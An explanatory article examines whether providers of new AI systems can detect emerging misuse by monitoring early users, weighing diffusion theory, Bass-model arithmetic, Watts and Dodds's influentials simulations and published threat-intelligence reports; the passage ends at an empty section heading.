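# Watching early adopters to catch misuse of new AI systems: diffusion theory, the influentials debate and the evidence

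## What it means to watch early users for misuse

To watch early users for misuse, the company that runs a newly released AI system (its provider) monitors a small group of the system's first users more closely than other users, hoping to see a new kind of harmful use before it becomes common. Holme (2018), in *Objective measures for sentinel surveillance in network epidemiology*, describes the public health version, in which officials test some hospitals, clinics or cattle farms for an infection more often than the rest.

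Providers test AI systems before release, but controlled tests cannot reproduce everything people will do with them. For that reason, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call for measurement after release as well. Forecasts of who will misuse a technology, and how, also go wrong. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, recall that US government analysts in the 1980s feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities. Likewise, a provider may prepare for terrorists seeking a chemical recipe and find them using the system to plan the timing and logistics of an attack. Investigators cannot read everything users type in the weeks after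 a release, so the provider has to decide whose use to look at first.

### Terms

An early user is one of the first people to use a newly released system, whatever their motives or connections. The sociologist Everett Rogers defined his better-known categories as shares of all eventual adopters, with "innovators" the first 2.5% and "early adopters" the next 13.5%, but nobody knows that total in the first weeks.

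Misuse means using an AI system to harm others, or in breach of the provider's rules against harm. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft set of voluntary guidelines, focuses more narrowly on deliberate misuse that harms public safety or national security. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists misuse among the intentional harms, separate from failures of the AI itself. For example, a fraudster who has a chatbot write to his victims is misusing it, whereas bad medical advice given to an honest user is a failure of the chatbot.

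A sentinel is a person or group that someone watches because what happens to them tends to happen to others later. The term comes from disease control, though network researchers often say "sensor". The review *Dogs (Canis familiaris) as Sentinels for Human Infectious Disease* gives the canary in the coal mine as the classic case. According to the review, the ideal sentinel shows a measurable response, may be more exposed or more susceptible than the population it stands for, and does not pass the disease on. A misuser does not meet the last requirement, because misuse harms victims for as long as the provider only watches.

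A hub is a person with far more connections than average, while an influential is a person who directly sways many more people than average. Hubs are not always influential. For example, an account with 50,000 followers may have very little effect on what any of them do.

Lead time is how long the whole population takes to reach a level of activity already seen in the watched group. If 0.2% of watched accounts run a certain scam in March, and 0.2% of all accounts run it in May, the lead time is two months. In *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, Christakis and Fowler (2010) picture it as a shift between two S-shaped curves of cumulative cases, with the watched group's curve rising earlier than everyone else's.

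### What a provider can see and do

A provider that runs a system on its own computers can keep records of accounts, prompts and replies. If the system works as an agent, the provider may also see which tools it calls and what commands it runs. Goldstein and Sastry point out that a provider could monitor some applications, suspicious users, or certain periods, such as the run-up to an election, more closely than others. Watching early users would be another form of this selective monitoring.

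*Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, a 2021 conference paper by Javadi, Norval and colleagues, distinguishes inspecting metadata from inspecting content, searching for known traits of misuse from searching for new patterns, and analysing one customer from analysing many together. Searching for new patterns matters most for catching a new misuse, because a filter built from past cases may have nothing to match it against. The provider also needs to compare customers to tell whether the group it is watching differs from everyone else.

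A provider can't see everything people do with its system. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people can run it out of the developer's sight. When another company builds a product on the system, the provider may know little about the product's users, and Rao and colleagues report that privacy commitments to business customers can block the sharing of activity logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes threat activity as seldom limited to one platform and not always limited to one AI model, so the first signs of misuse may be in a competitor's records. Activity on a stolen access key can also look like that of the customer who owns it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen keys to attack several victims.

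A provider that finds misuse has several options. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company's investigators review the activity, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. They use what they learn to improve the company's policies and its classifiers (programs that flag or block harmful requests), and warn governments or other companies when relevant. NIST's guidelines also list stronger measures, such as restricting risky features to users who are less likely to misuse them, returning to an earlier version of a model, or withdrawing the model altogether. To save effort, the guidelines suggest scanning with cheap automated tools and having people check what the tools find.

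### Two clocks

After a release, the system spreads as more people sign up for it, and a particular way of misusing it spreads at a different pace.

Suppose a provider releases a system in January. One person joins on the first day and writes ordinary software with it for a year. Another joins in June and within an hour is using it to impersonate a bank. The second person adopted the system late but may well be the first to misuse it in this way, and a scheme that watched only January's accounts would miss the case. Goldstein and Sastry allow for such late arrivals when they warn that people with harmful aims could start using AI tools even if they ignored earlier generations. Someone who adopts a system early can also adopt a misuse late, for example by joining on the first day and taking up the misuse months later, after seeing others profit from it.

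A new release restarts the adoption of a model but not necessarily the spread of a misuse, because people can bring methods with them from an older model. In November 2025 Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026 the company's investigators were finding the same method in every class of attacker they studied, from state services to lone individuals, and publicly available software reproduced much of it. Only one case of misuse involved the company's Fable or Mythos-class models, and that was illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and novel, so they are poor evidence of how fast an ordinary misuse spreads. They also don't show how much attackers copied one another and how much they developed the method independently.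 They do show that the date an account first used a given model can be a bad guide to how early its owner took up a misuse.

"Watch the early users" can therefore mean two things. A provider can watch the first people to use the system, whom it can list by sign-up date. Or it can watch the people likely to be the first to misuse it, which is closer to what it wants but requires a way to recognise them before they do so.

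### Causing spread and showing it early

A person can spread a misuse by teaching others, selling a kit or posting instructions, and can reveal it to anyone watching by being among the first to take it up. People can do either without the other. Someone who writes a popular guide to a scam but never runs it spreads the scam widely and leaves nothing in the provider's logs. A solitary fraudster who thinks of the same trick and tells nobody doesn't spread it, but still gives useful warning if many others are about to think of it.

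For very small networks, Holme (2017), in *Three faces of node importance in network epidemiology*, calculates exactly who would start the largest outbreak, whose vaccination would shrink outbreaks the most, and on whom a sensor would detect an outbreak soonest. In the model, an infected person infects each neighbour at one fixed rate and recovers at another. In one network of six people joined by eight links, when the infection spreads fast enough, the best pair to start from, the best pair to vaccinate and the best pair to watch have no member in common. The answers overlap more when the infection rate is low. Such small networks prove that these roles can fall to different people, but they give little evidence of how often this happens among millions of people.

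The distinction also affects what a provider should expect from a ban. In a large network, vaccinating one person or a few has no measurable effect on an epidemic, according to *A map of approaches to temporal networks* (2021). Christakis and Fowler similarly remark that vaccinating the people in a sentinel group would probably do nothing to control a wide epidemic. Banning a handful of early misusers may likewise do little to slow a misuse that others can discover for themselves, though what the provider learned from those accounts could still be very useful.

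Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds concluded from simulations that unusually influential people seldom drive large cascades (chains of adoptions in which earlier ones trigger each later one). If they are right, a provider should not count on stopping a misuse by finding the few people who promote it. Early users might still be useful as sentinels, though, because even people who influence nobody can show the provider a misuse before it spreads.

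One reason some people are reached early is their position in a network. Something that passes from person to person tends to reach the centre sooner, because people there are fewer steps away from the average member. Garcia-Herranz, Moro Egido and colleagues (2012), in *Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks*, stress that this advantage depends on contagion. When a message is broadcast, everyone in the network is equally likely to receive it. If a national newspaper published a way round a system's safeguards, for example, people at the centre would have no head start in learning about it.

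Someone may also find a misuse early because they spend ten hours a day with a system, or because they already make a living from fraud, without being at the centre of a social network. A provider that looks for well-connected users needs to know who is connected to whom, which it may not be able to tell from its own logs. A provider that looks for users inclined to misuse the system needs some sign of motive or past conduct.

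### Three conditions

For a sentinel scheme to work, three things have to be true:

1. The misuse shows up in a small group that the provider can identify.
2. It shows up there before it is common elsewhere.
3. The gap is long enough to act in.

These tests apply to all the evidence, including diffusion theory, simulations, flu studies, drug surveillance and AI companies' own records. A finding can satisfy one test without bearing on the others.

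The first condition is about concentration, which can be measured as enrichment: how many times more common a misuse is in the watched group than among all users. Suppose 100 of a million users misuse a system in some way. A random sample of 10,000 accounts would contain about one of them. If a watched group of 10,000 contains 20, the rate is 0.2% in the group against 0.01% overall, so the enrichment is 20. That is a large advantage, but it helps less when the misuse is very rare. If only one user in the million is a misuser, the same enrichment gives a 20% chance that this person is in the watched group. The provider would then miss the case four times in five, which is a high failure rate for a misuse so severe that a single instance is a disaster.

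Enrichment is also easy to overstate. Goldstein and Sastry warn that many malicious uses go undetected, and that conclusions are biased if the undetected cases differ systematically from the detected ones. A provider that examines early users more closely than others will find more misuse among them even if they misuse the system no more than anyone else. To compare the two groups fairly, the provider needs to examine the other users just as closely, or at least a random sample of them.

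Concentration does not guarantee the second condition. A misuse may stay within one criminal circle for years and never spread, so watching that circle gives no warning even though the misuse is highly concentrated there. A misuse may also begin everywhere in the same week. Christakis and Fowler suggest following a random group alongside the sentinels and checking when their curves diverge, which helps to distinguish a real lead from a general rise.

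The third condition depends heavily on speed. Suppose that a misuse grows at the same steady rate in the watched group and among all users, with a doubling time *d*, and that the enrichment is *E*. The whole population then reaches the watched group's present level after log₂*E* doublings, so that

lead time = *d* × log₂*E*

With an enrichment of 20, the lead time is nearly nine weeks if the misuse doubles every two weeks, and nearly nine days if it doubles every two days. The provider has to notice the signal, confirm it, and build and release a safeguard within that time. Doubling the enrichment adds only one doubling time to the lead, so it helps little when misuse spreads in days.

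A scheme can have a good average lead time and still miss most misuse. Holme separates the time to detection, which counts only the outbreaks that reach a sentinel, from the frequency of detection, which is the share of outbreaks that do. The two measures can rank the same people very differently. For example, a group of early users might give two months' warning of the misuses it reveals, but reveal only one in ten of all misuses.

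Such a scheme is even harder to judge afterwards. If the provider acts in time, the misuse stays rare, and the records look much as they would if the misuse had died out on its own.

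## Rogers's adopter categories and what they say about early users

Rogers's categories grew out of research on farming. In 1941 Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, sociologists in Iowa, interviewed 259 farmers about a new seed, hybrid corn. It yielded about 20% more per acre than older varieties, but farmers had to buy it again every year. The farmers lived in the communities of Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*.

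Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, recounts Ryan and Gross's findings on how farmers adopted hybrid corn seed. All but two of the farmers adopted it between 1928 and 1941. Only 10% had done so by 1933, but 40% had by 1936, and adoption slowed again once few farmers were left to convert, so the running total follows an S-shaped curve. Ryan and Gross, in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, note that some farmers were using the seed ten years or more before others.

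The first farmers to adopt had larger farms, higher incomes and more schooling than the rest, and they made more trips to Des Moines, the nearest big city. The typical farmer first heard of the seed from a salesman, but neighbours did the most to persuade him. On average, farmers adopted the seed about nine years after hearing of it. They recalled all these dates from memory, up to 13 years after the event. Ryan and Gross did not ask which farmers had learned from which, so they had to infer the neighbours' influence without data on who knew whom.

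### Where the cut-offs come from

Rogers observed that the number of people adopting an innovation each year tends to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. He therefore divided adopters by how many standard deviations (a measure of spread) they fall before or after the average adoption date. Innovators adopt more than two standard deviations before the average. They make up about 2.3% of a normal distribution, which Rogers rounds to 2.5%. Early adopters come between two and one standard deviations before the average and make up about 13.6%, which he rounds to 13.5%. The remaining groups are the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and the laggards (16%). Among 259 farmers, the first six or seven would be innovators and the next 35 early adopters.

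Rogers calls his adopter categories ideal types, meaning simplified descriptions used for comparison. He says there are no sharp breaks between them.

The percentages are shares of eventual adopters, so each misuse of a system has its own innovators. If 4,000 people will eventually run a certain scam on a system with ten million users, the scam's innovators are the first 100 people to run it, not the first 250,000 to sign up for the system.

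### Which group would make the better sentinel?

Rogers describes innovators as venturesome. They enjoy risk, can afford to lose money on ideas that fail, and often have friends among other innovators who live far away. They bring new ideas into a community from outside, but their neighbours may not respect or follow them. Early adopters are better integrated into the local community, and in most communities they include more opinion leaders (influentials) than any other category. Other people check with them before trying something new, and early adopters have to choose carefully what they adopt to keep that standing.

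In Rogers's scheme, watching innovators would reveal a new misuse sooner but raise more false alarms, because innovators try many things that never catch on. What early adopters take up is more likely to spread, but by the time the last of them have adopted a misuse, 16% of its eventual users are already active. Rogers thinks an innovation takes off between 10% and 25% adoption and is probably impossible to stop after that. A provider that waited for the more respected early adopters to take up a misuse might therefore have very little time left to stop it.

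A study that Rogers recounts gives another reason to doubt that respected people would be the first to misuse a new AI system. Marshall Becker surveyed 95 directors of local health departments about two new programmes. Opinion leaders were the first to adopt measles immunisation, which suited what the departments already did. But directors whom their peers rated as socially marginal were the first to adopt diabetes screening, which intruded on the work of private doctors. The opinion leaders knew about the screening but waited until others had shown that it was socially safe.

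Rogers (2003), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, gives a similar case from a Peruvian village where custom reserved boiled water for the sick. After a health worker's two-year campaign, only eleven of about 200 families had started boiling their water. One of the women she persuaded was a migrant from the highlands whom the villagers had never fully accepted, so she had little to lose by defying them. Valente (2012), in *Network Interventions*, a review of ways to use social networks to change behaviour, also notes that leaders have a stake in the status quo. New ideas often come from people at the edge of a network, who have contacts elsewhere or feel less pressure to conform.

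Most communities disapprove of fraud and harassment, so the first people to misuse a new AI system should be people whom few others follow, as with diabetes screening but not measles immunisation. The opposite may be true in a group that approves of misuse, such as a forum for fraudsters. Rogers finds that opinion leaders are more likely to be innovators where a group's norms favour change, so a respected member of such a forum could well be among the first to try a new scam.

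Rogers's finding that early adopters tend to be richer and better educated probably applies less well to AI misuse. It comes largely from lawful innovations that cost money, such as seed and farm equipment, whereas a fraudster can try a chatbot for almost nothing. The anthropologist Frank Cancian argued that even among farmers the pattern reverses around the middle while an innovation is still uncertain. People somewhat below the middle in wealth and status then adopt sooner than people somewhat above it, because they have less to lose. Of 49 sets of farming data, 23 fitted his prediction and 26 did not, so the evidence is inconclusive.

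### Uses that the maker did not plan

Rogers defines re-invention as the degree to which users change an innovation as they adopt and use it. Until the mid-1970s researchers mostly treated such changes as noise, but they found many once they looked. In one study of 104 adoptions of innovations by Californian mental health agencies, the agencies had changed the innovation in 55. Rogers expects more re-invention when the innovation is a general tool with many possible applications, and he gives the computer as an example. A chatbot that will attempt almost any written task is also such a tool. Much misuse is re-invention in this sense, as when a fraudster uses a writing assistant to run many romance scams at once.

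Rogers's example of harmful re-invention is aircraft hijacking. The United States had about seventy hijackings between 1968 and mid-1970, mostly to Cuba, and about 80% succeeded. The government and the airlines responded with passenger screening and a profile of the typical hijacker. Hijackers then began to demand ransoms, and their success rate fell to 66%, then to 29% in a third wave from mid-1971 to mid-1972. Rogers thinks the hijackers had no direct contact with each other and learned from news reports which techniques worked. He credits much of the decline to journalists, who agreed to stop publishing hijackers' names and methods. However, the authorities were tightening security during the same years, so we can't tell from these figures how much the news blackout achieved.

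The hijackings illustrate several difficulties for a provider. Someone who could recognise one technique might not recognise its replacement, and the first people to try the replacement might not be the ones who pioneered the original. The techniques also spread through newspapers and television, so watching well-connected people would have given little warning.

Rogers also discusses unanticipated consequences, which are changes that the members of a community neither intend nor recognise. Missionaries in Australia gave steel axes to the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people who had used stone ones. The missionaries correctly expected people to cut wood with the axes, but did not foresee the effects of giving them to women and young men. Only men had owned the stone axes, and women and children had borrowed them from fathers, husbands or uncles. Now elders often had to borrow steel axes from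 women and younger men, and the festivals at which the tribes had traded for stone axes declined.

Misuse fits this idea only in part, because the provider may not have anticipated it but the misuser intends it. Nobody may intend or foresee the effect of many people misusing a system at once. One person who posts ten fake reviews does little damage, but if thousands do it, nobody can trust the ratings on the site. Rogers warns that those who introduce an innovation often can't know its unanticipated consequences until many people have adopted it. Watching early users could show a provider that people are writing fake reviews, but not what will happen to the site when many more do.

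### Concealment

Rogers uses "observability" to mean how easily other people can see an innovation's results. He holds that more observable innovations spread faster, because people can watch a neighbour succeed before risking anything themselves. The evidence for this is not especially strong, and a review of 75 studies that he cites found better evidence for the effects of an innovation's advantages, its complexity and its fit with people's existing values and habits.

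Misusers have reasons to hide what they do from the provider, the police and their victims, and they may also want to hide it from each other. Rogers calculates that the first farmers to plant hybrid corn earned almost $2,500 more from it than the last, partly because corn prices stayed higher until most farmers had adopted the seed. A new fraud also pays best while few people know about it, before banks learn to recognise it and rivals reach the same victims.

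Misuse should spread more slowly by imitation when potential imitators cannot see it. A scam hidden from the provider can still spread this way if the misuser shows it to friends or sells instructions. Secrecy also does not stop other people from thinking of the same scam themselves.

### The Bass model

Frank Bass's *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) combines independent adoption and imitation in one equation. Bass tested the model on sales of eleven kinds of durable goods, and it predicted the timing and size of the sales peak well. *Diffusion of New Products*, a later review, reports the same pattern for many products in many countries.

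The model gives everyone who has not yet adopted the same chance of doing so at any moment. That chance has a constant part, *p*, which represents adoption regardless of what others have done. It also has a part that grows as others adopt, *q* times *F*, where *F* is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. The rate of adoption among those remaining is therefore *p* + *qF*, and the share who have adopted by time *t* is

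F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Marketing textbooks often use average values of *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38 per year. At the start, people adopt at a rate of 0.03 a year. Once half have adopted, the rate among the others is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.22, about seven times as high. To find when a given share has adopted, one can rearrange the formula:

t = ln[(1 + (q/p)F) / (1 − F)] / (p + q)

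With the textbook values, 2.5% have adopted after about 0.7 years, 16% after 3.1 years and half after 6.6 years.

Misuse of an AI system could spread much faster than refrigerators did. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of the eventual misusers take up a misuse within 12 weeks and that the curve keeps the same shape. The first 2.5% would then have adopted it after about 1.3 weeks, and the first 16% after about 5.7 weeks. A provider that recognised the misuse at 2.5% would have more than ten weeks before the halfway point, and one that recognised it at 16% would have about six.

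The result also depends on the values of *p* and *q*. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing notes, gives published averages ranging from 0.0007 to 0.03 for *p* and from 0.38 to 0.53 for *q*. The textbook pair combines the highest average for independent adoption (*p*) with the lowest for imitation (*q*). The table compares it with the lowest *p* and highest *q*. The halfway point is again 12 weeks. The last row uses the textbook pair and its time scale but halves *q* to roughly represent concealment.

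| Values per year, before rescaling | 2.5% have adopted | 16% have adopted | 50% have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.03, *q* = 0.38 (textbook pair) | 1.3 weeks | 5.7 weeks | 12 weeks |
| *p* = 0.0007, *q* = 0.53 (opposite extreme) | 5.5 weeks | 9.0 weeks | 12 weeks |
| *p* = 0.03, *q* = 0.19 (less imitation) | 1.4 weeks | 7.3 weeks | 17.7 weeks |

When almost everyone learns from others, the misuse stays rare for longer and then rises steeply. In the second row, a provider that noticed it at the 16% mark would have only three weeks before the halfway point. When misusers conceal what they do, the first ones appear at nearly the same time as before, because most of them did not need to copy anyone, but the halfway point comes almost six weeks later. Secrecy among misusers could therefore give a provider more warning, as long as it can still recognise the misuse in its own records. The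 extra weeks may not help if misusers hide it from the provider too.

With the textbook values, imitation overtakes independent adoption only after about 8% have adopted. If misuse spread the same way, most of the very first misusers would have found it for themselves, so a provider that traced one misuser's contacts would miss many of the others.

### Is being early a lasting trait?

Everyone in the Bass model is alike. The people who adopt first do so by chance, and the total still follows an S-curve whenever *q* is larger than *p*. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, use this point against Rogers, who had written that the curve gets its shape because opinion leaders adopt and tell others. They grant that real opinion leaders may still matter even though the model does without them. (Their own simulations mostly use a different rule, in which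 people adopt once a set fraction of those who influence them has done so.)

The value of a sentinel scheme depends heavily on whether real people resemble those in the model. If being early is pure chance, the accounts that were first to one misuse are no more likely than others to be first to the next. Watching them would then give an enrichment of 1, no better than watching a random sample.

Rogers's categories cannot settle this, because researchers assign them after the fact. Calling someone an innovator only means that the person turned out to adopt early. The same person can also get different labels for different innovations. In 1954 Rogers interviewed an Iowa farmer who refused all agricultural chemicals because, he said, they killed the earthworms and songbirds in his fields. Rogers's scale counted chemicals among the innovations, so it classed him as a laggard. By 1983 the government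 had banned several of the chemicals, and Rogers wrote that by the standards of the day the man was a "superinnovator" in organic farming.

A guide from the University of Wisconsin Extension likewise says that people can fall into different categories for different innovations. Influence can also be limited to particular subjects. When Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld studied women in Decatur, Illinois, only a third of the opinion leaders they found had influence in more than one of four areas, which included fashion and public affairs.

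Defenders of the categories can reply that researchers seldom rely on a single innovation. Rogers's scale combined about a dozen, and early adopters shared many traits across hundreds of studies. By the late 1960s, some statistical models using such traits accounted for up to about 80% of the variation in how early people adopted. This is good evidence that early adoption is not pure chance, but weaker evidence that anyone could have identified early adopters in advance, because the researchers fitted their models to adoptions that had already happened. Rogers also admits that the studies show only which traits correlate with early adoption, not which ones cause it.

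Another reply accepts Bass's approach but drops the assumption that all buyers are alike. In *New Product Diffusion with Influentials and Imitators* (2007), Christophe Van den Bulte and Yogesh Joshi divide the market into people who keep up with new developments and people who copy them. *Market Entry and Diffusion*, from the same marketing notes, reports that their model outperforms the standard one, which mixes both motives in every buyer. Their model can also account for the dip that sometimes appears between the early and later parts of a sales curve. But it performs only about as well as another variant of the mixed model, so a good fit to total sales doesn't prove that the two groups exist. A good fit also doesn't show a provider which accounts belong to which group.

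Valente reports that at least 20 published studies, most of them randomised trials, recruited opinion leaders to promote a change in behaviour, often a medical practice. The researchers asked people in each network to name others, and chose the 10% to 15% with the most nominations. Such trials can test whether recruiting opinion leaders speeds up adoption, but they provide little evidence on whether those leaders would have adopted early on their own, which is what the designers of a sentinel scheme need to know.

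Valente also discusses how to find people who adopt before most of their contacts do, and says this requires records of who adopted a related innovation in the past. A provider could try this with misuse by listing the accounts that were early to one scam and seeing whether they turn up unusually often among the early cases of the next, while checking a random sample of other accounts just as closely. But a provider normally bans the people it catches. Those who come back use new names, and unless the provider can link their new accounts to the old ones, it loses the record it would need.

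## Watts and Dodds's simulations of influential people

A provider that can't tell which users tend to adopt early might watch the best-connected ones instead, hoping that what they take up will later spread to everyone else. That hope depends partly on what Watts and Dodds call the influentials hypothesis, the idea that a minority of people who influence an exceptional number of their peers are important in forming public opinion. Watts and Dodds tested it in 2007 by simulating how a choice spreads from person to person under a range of assumptions.

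### Where the idea came from

In the 1940s Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues at Columbia University studied how Americans decided whom to vote for. In *A Revision of the Two-step Flow of Communications Hypothesis*, Van den Ban quotes their conclusion that opinion leaders often picked up ideas from newspapers and radio and passed them on to less active people. Katz and Lazarsfeld developed this "two-step flow" into a theory in a 1955 book. Until then the usual view was that the media influenced each person separately.

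The opinion leaders in this theory are ordinary people whose friends and neighbours take their views seriously, not politicians or celebrities. Watts and Dodds cite a count of more than 3,900 studies of influentials, opinion leaders and personal influence published in the following decades. But about twenty years after the voting study, van den Ban wrote that most researchers already thought real life was more complicated than the hypothesis.

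Two popular books then made much larger claims. In *The Tipping Point* (2000), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell wrote that social epidemics are "driven by the efforts of a handful of exceptional people" (quoted in *The Power of Being Influenced*, Science News). Ed Keller and Jon Berry's *The Influentials* (2003) put the number of influential people at one American in ten, counting anyone who scored in the top 10% on a test of opinion leadership.

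Katz and Lazarsfeld defined opinion leaders by their influence on people in their immediate environment. Watts and Dodds object that nobody had explained how influence over a few friends leads to change across a whole country. If an idea has to pass through many steps, whether it spreads depends on people the opinion leader never meets. In one study they cite, 90% of recommendation chains went beyond a single step, and 38% involved at least four people.

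### How the model works

The model uses a threshold rule, under which a person adopts something only once a set fraction of the people who influence them has done so. The sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a rule of this kind in 1978, using the example of a crowd on the edge of a riot. One person will riot unprompted, another will join after seeing one rioter, a third after seeing two, and so on until everyone is rioting. In *Threshold Models of Social Influence* (2009), Watts and Dodds point out that this result is fragile. If the person who would have joined after seeing three rioters needs to see four instead, the riot stops at three people, yet an observer would have great difficulty telling the two crowds apart beforehand.

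Granovetter's rioters can all see each other. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, adapted the rule to large populations, in which each person pays attention to only a few others. The 2007 simulations build on that version and go as follows:

1. Create 10,000 people, and let each influence some number of others chosen at random. Most of these numbers are close to the average, which the researchers vary to make the network sparser or denser.
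2. Label the 10% who influence the most people as influentials. Watts and Dodds also tried other cut-offs and reached similar conclusions.
3. Give people thresholds. In the main results the average threshold is 0.18, so a typical person adopts once 18% of those who influence them have adopted.
4. Pick one person at random and make that person adopt.
5. Let everyone else respond, step by step, until nobody changes any more, and count the adopters. Watts and Dodds call a cascade "global" if it reaches more than 1,000 of the 10,000 people.
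6. Start again with a new network and a new starter, many times over.

The researchers can then compare the cascades that influentials start with those that average people start.

### Why hubs are hard to move

If one of a person's *k* contacts has adopted, the person will adopt only if that fraction, 1/*k*, is at least as large as the threshold. With a threshold of 0.18, a single adopter can persuade only someone with five or fewer contacts to adopt, because one in five is 20% but one in six is less than 17%. Someone with eight contacts needs two adopters among them, and someone with 50 needs nine.

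In this model, people who influence many others are also influenced by many others, so they are hard to persuade. They could still start a cascade if something outside the network persuaded them. But they rarely pass on a cascade in its early stages, when adopters are so scattered that hardly anyone knows two of them.

Watts calls people "vulnerable" if a single adopting contact is enough to make them adopt. A vulnerable person with only one contact can't carry a cascade further, because that contact has already adopted. At a threshold of 0.18, therefore, the early spread passes through people with two to five contacts.

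A large cascade also requires these vulnerable people to form a connected cluster that extends across the whole network. If people have too few contacts on average, the network splits into separate groups and the cascade can't leave the one where it started. If they have too many, hardly anyone is vulnerable. Watts calls the range between these extremes the cascade window. When everyone has a threshold of 0.18, his formula gives a window from about one to just under six contacts on average. At an average of three, about 92% of people have five contacts or fewer, which is few enough to be vulnerable. At an average of ten, only about 7% do, and a choice that starts with one person soon dies out.

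Once the vulnerable cluster has adopted, hubs have several adopting contacts and begin to adopt too. In Watts's simulations, a cascade that got this far usually reached nearly everyone connected to the starter, directly or through others.

Near the dense edge of the window, large cascades are very rare but enormous. In one set of 1,000 trials, 999 cascades stayed small and one spread to almost the entire network. The starter of that large cascade would not have looked unusual in advance. If a misuse spread this way, a provider could see it fail to spread many times and wrongly conclude that it never would.

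### Who starts large cascades

When people influence three others on average, an influential directly influences about six, but Watts and Dodds found that cascades started by influentials were barely larger than those started by average people. Almost anyone could start a large cascade, but only inside the cascade window.

A formula in Watts's earlier paper helps to explain why a hub's extra contacts make so little difference. If the vulnerable cluster contains a share *S* of the population, the chance that a starter with *k* contacts touches it, and so sets off a large cascade, is

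P = 1 − (1 − S)^k

When the cluster contains 70% of people, a starter with three contacts succeeds about 97% of the time and a starter with six about 99.9%. Doubling the contacts hardly matters because success was already almost certain. When the cluster contains only 1% of people, the chances are about 3% and 6%, so doubling the contacts nearly doubles the chance of success.

The second case corresponds to the edges of the window, where large cascades are only just possible. Influentials had a clear advantage there, but in most of that region it was smaller than their advantage in direct influence. People with twice the influence started cascades more than twice as large only in a narrow strip near the dense edge.

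Press accounts of Watts's work went further. The Society Pages quotes a *Fast Company* article saying that "your average slob" was as likely to start a big trend as a well-connected person. In the 2007 simulations, though, influentials usually did better than average people, but by less than their number of contacts would suggest.

### Hyperinfluentials and groups

One objection to this model is that its influentials are not very influential. In a typical network where each person influenced three others on average, the most influential of the 10,000 people influenced only 12. Watts and Dodds therefore built networks with the same average in which influence was spread much less evenly, and the top person influenced 119 others. They call people with this much influence hyperinfluentials.

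Hyperinfluentials mattered more. At the sparse edge of the window, influentials in these unequal networks started cascades more than ten times as large as those average people started, even though they directly influenced only about six times as many people. But the cascades that influentials started in the unequal networks were still smaller, on average, than those that average people started in the ordinary networks. When a few people hold so many of the connections, easily influenced people have fewer, so they can't spread the cascade as far.

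Hsiao and Christakis (2026) similarly argue in *The Influence “Paradox”* that, in campaigns to change behaviour, targeting well-connected people becomes less effective when ties are concentrated on a few of them, especially if the behaviour needs a lot of social reinforcement.

Watts and Dodds doubted that hyperinfluentials exist, since they knew of no study in which anyone had directly influenced more than 100 others. They meant personal influence, and they considered a popular blogger more like a newspaper columnist than a trusted friend. By that standard, their model doesn't cover someone who sells a fraud kit to thousands of strangers online. Such a seller's influence may still not reach far beyond the buyers. *Influential Networks* (Centola, 2019) describes news stories that spread from accounts with more than 100,000 followers. These accounts strongly affected their own followers but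 had far less effect on their followers' followers.

Real people also belong to groups such as families, workplaces and clubs. When Watts and Dodds added groups to the model, large cascades became possible in denser networks, because members of a group can reinforce each other. Influentials generally became less important. In some networks where people had most of their ties inside their own group, influentials started smaller cascades than average people, because they tended to belong to groups with other influentials, who were hard to persuade.

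In their 2009 chapter, Watts and Dodds compared three ways of starting a cascade in networks with groups: one person, ten people scattered at random, and a close-knit group of ten. The close-knit group generally did best. It could set off large cascades even where the average person had ten times as many contacts as the most connected vulnerable person. A provider that watched only hubs could likewise miss a misuse that took hold in a private chat of ten friends, none of whom has a large following.

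### When one contact can be enough

The threshold rule makes hubs hard to influence by construction, so Watts and Dodds also tried a rule with the opposite effect. Under simple contagion, each contact with an adopter carries its own independent chance of adoption, as with flu. The Bass model belongs to the same family. If that chance is *b*, someone with *m* adopting contacts adopts with probability

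1 − (1 − b)^m

Whether a person adopts here depends on how many adopters they know, and contacts who haven't adopted don't make them less likely to do so. Hubs know more people, so they tend to know more adopters and are more easily influenced than anyone else.

Under this rule, cascades no longer failed above a certain density. They became larger and more frequent as the networks became denser. Yet influentials had even less of an advantage as starters than under the threshold rule, because average people also started large cascades, which left influentials little room to do better. Even for hyperinfluentials, this advantage never matched their advantage in direct influence.

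### Influentials as early adopters

Watts and Dodds looked separately at whether influentials are among the first to follow, which matters more for a sentinel scheme than whether they start cascades. They use "early adopter" to mean anyone who will adopt once a single contact has, whereas Rogers used the term differently. They then measured the influence of the people who adopted at each stage of a large cascade.

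Under the threshold rule, whether early adopters were more influential than average depended on the density of the network. When people had an average of 1.5 contacts, almost everyone was easy to influence, and the first adopters were more influential than average. When the average was 5.75, the first adopters were substantially less influential than average, because people with many contacts needed more than one of those contacts to adopt before they did. Even in the sparse networks, the first adopters were on average less influential than the most influential 10% of people. Adding groups did not change this pattern. In the unequal networks, early adopters were generally even less influential.

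Under simple contagion, the first adopters were more influential than average in both sparse and dense networks. In ordinary networks they fell short of the top 10%, but in sparse networks with hyperinfluentials, the first two generations of adopters were clearly influentials. Hyperinfluentials therefore adopted very early under simple contagion, the rule that gave them the least advantage as starters.

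### Caveats and replies

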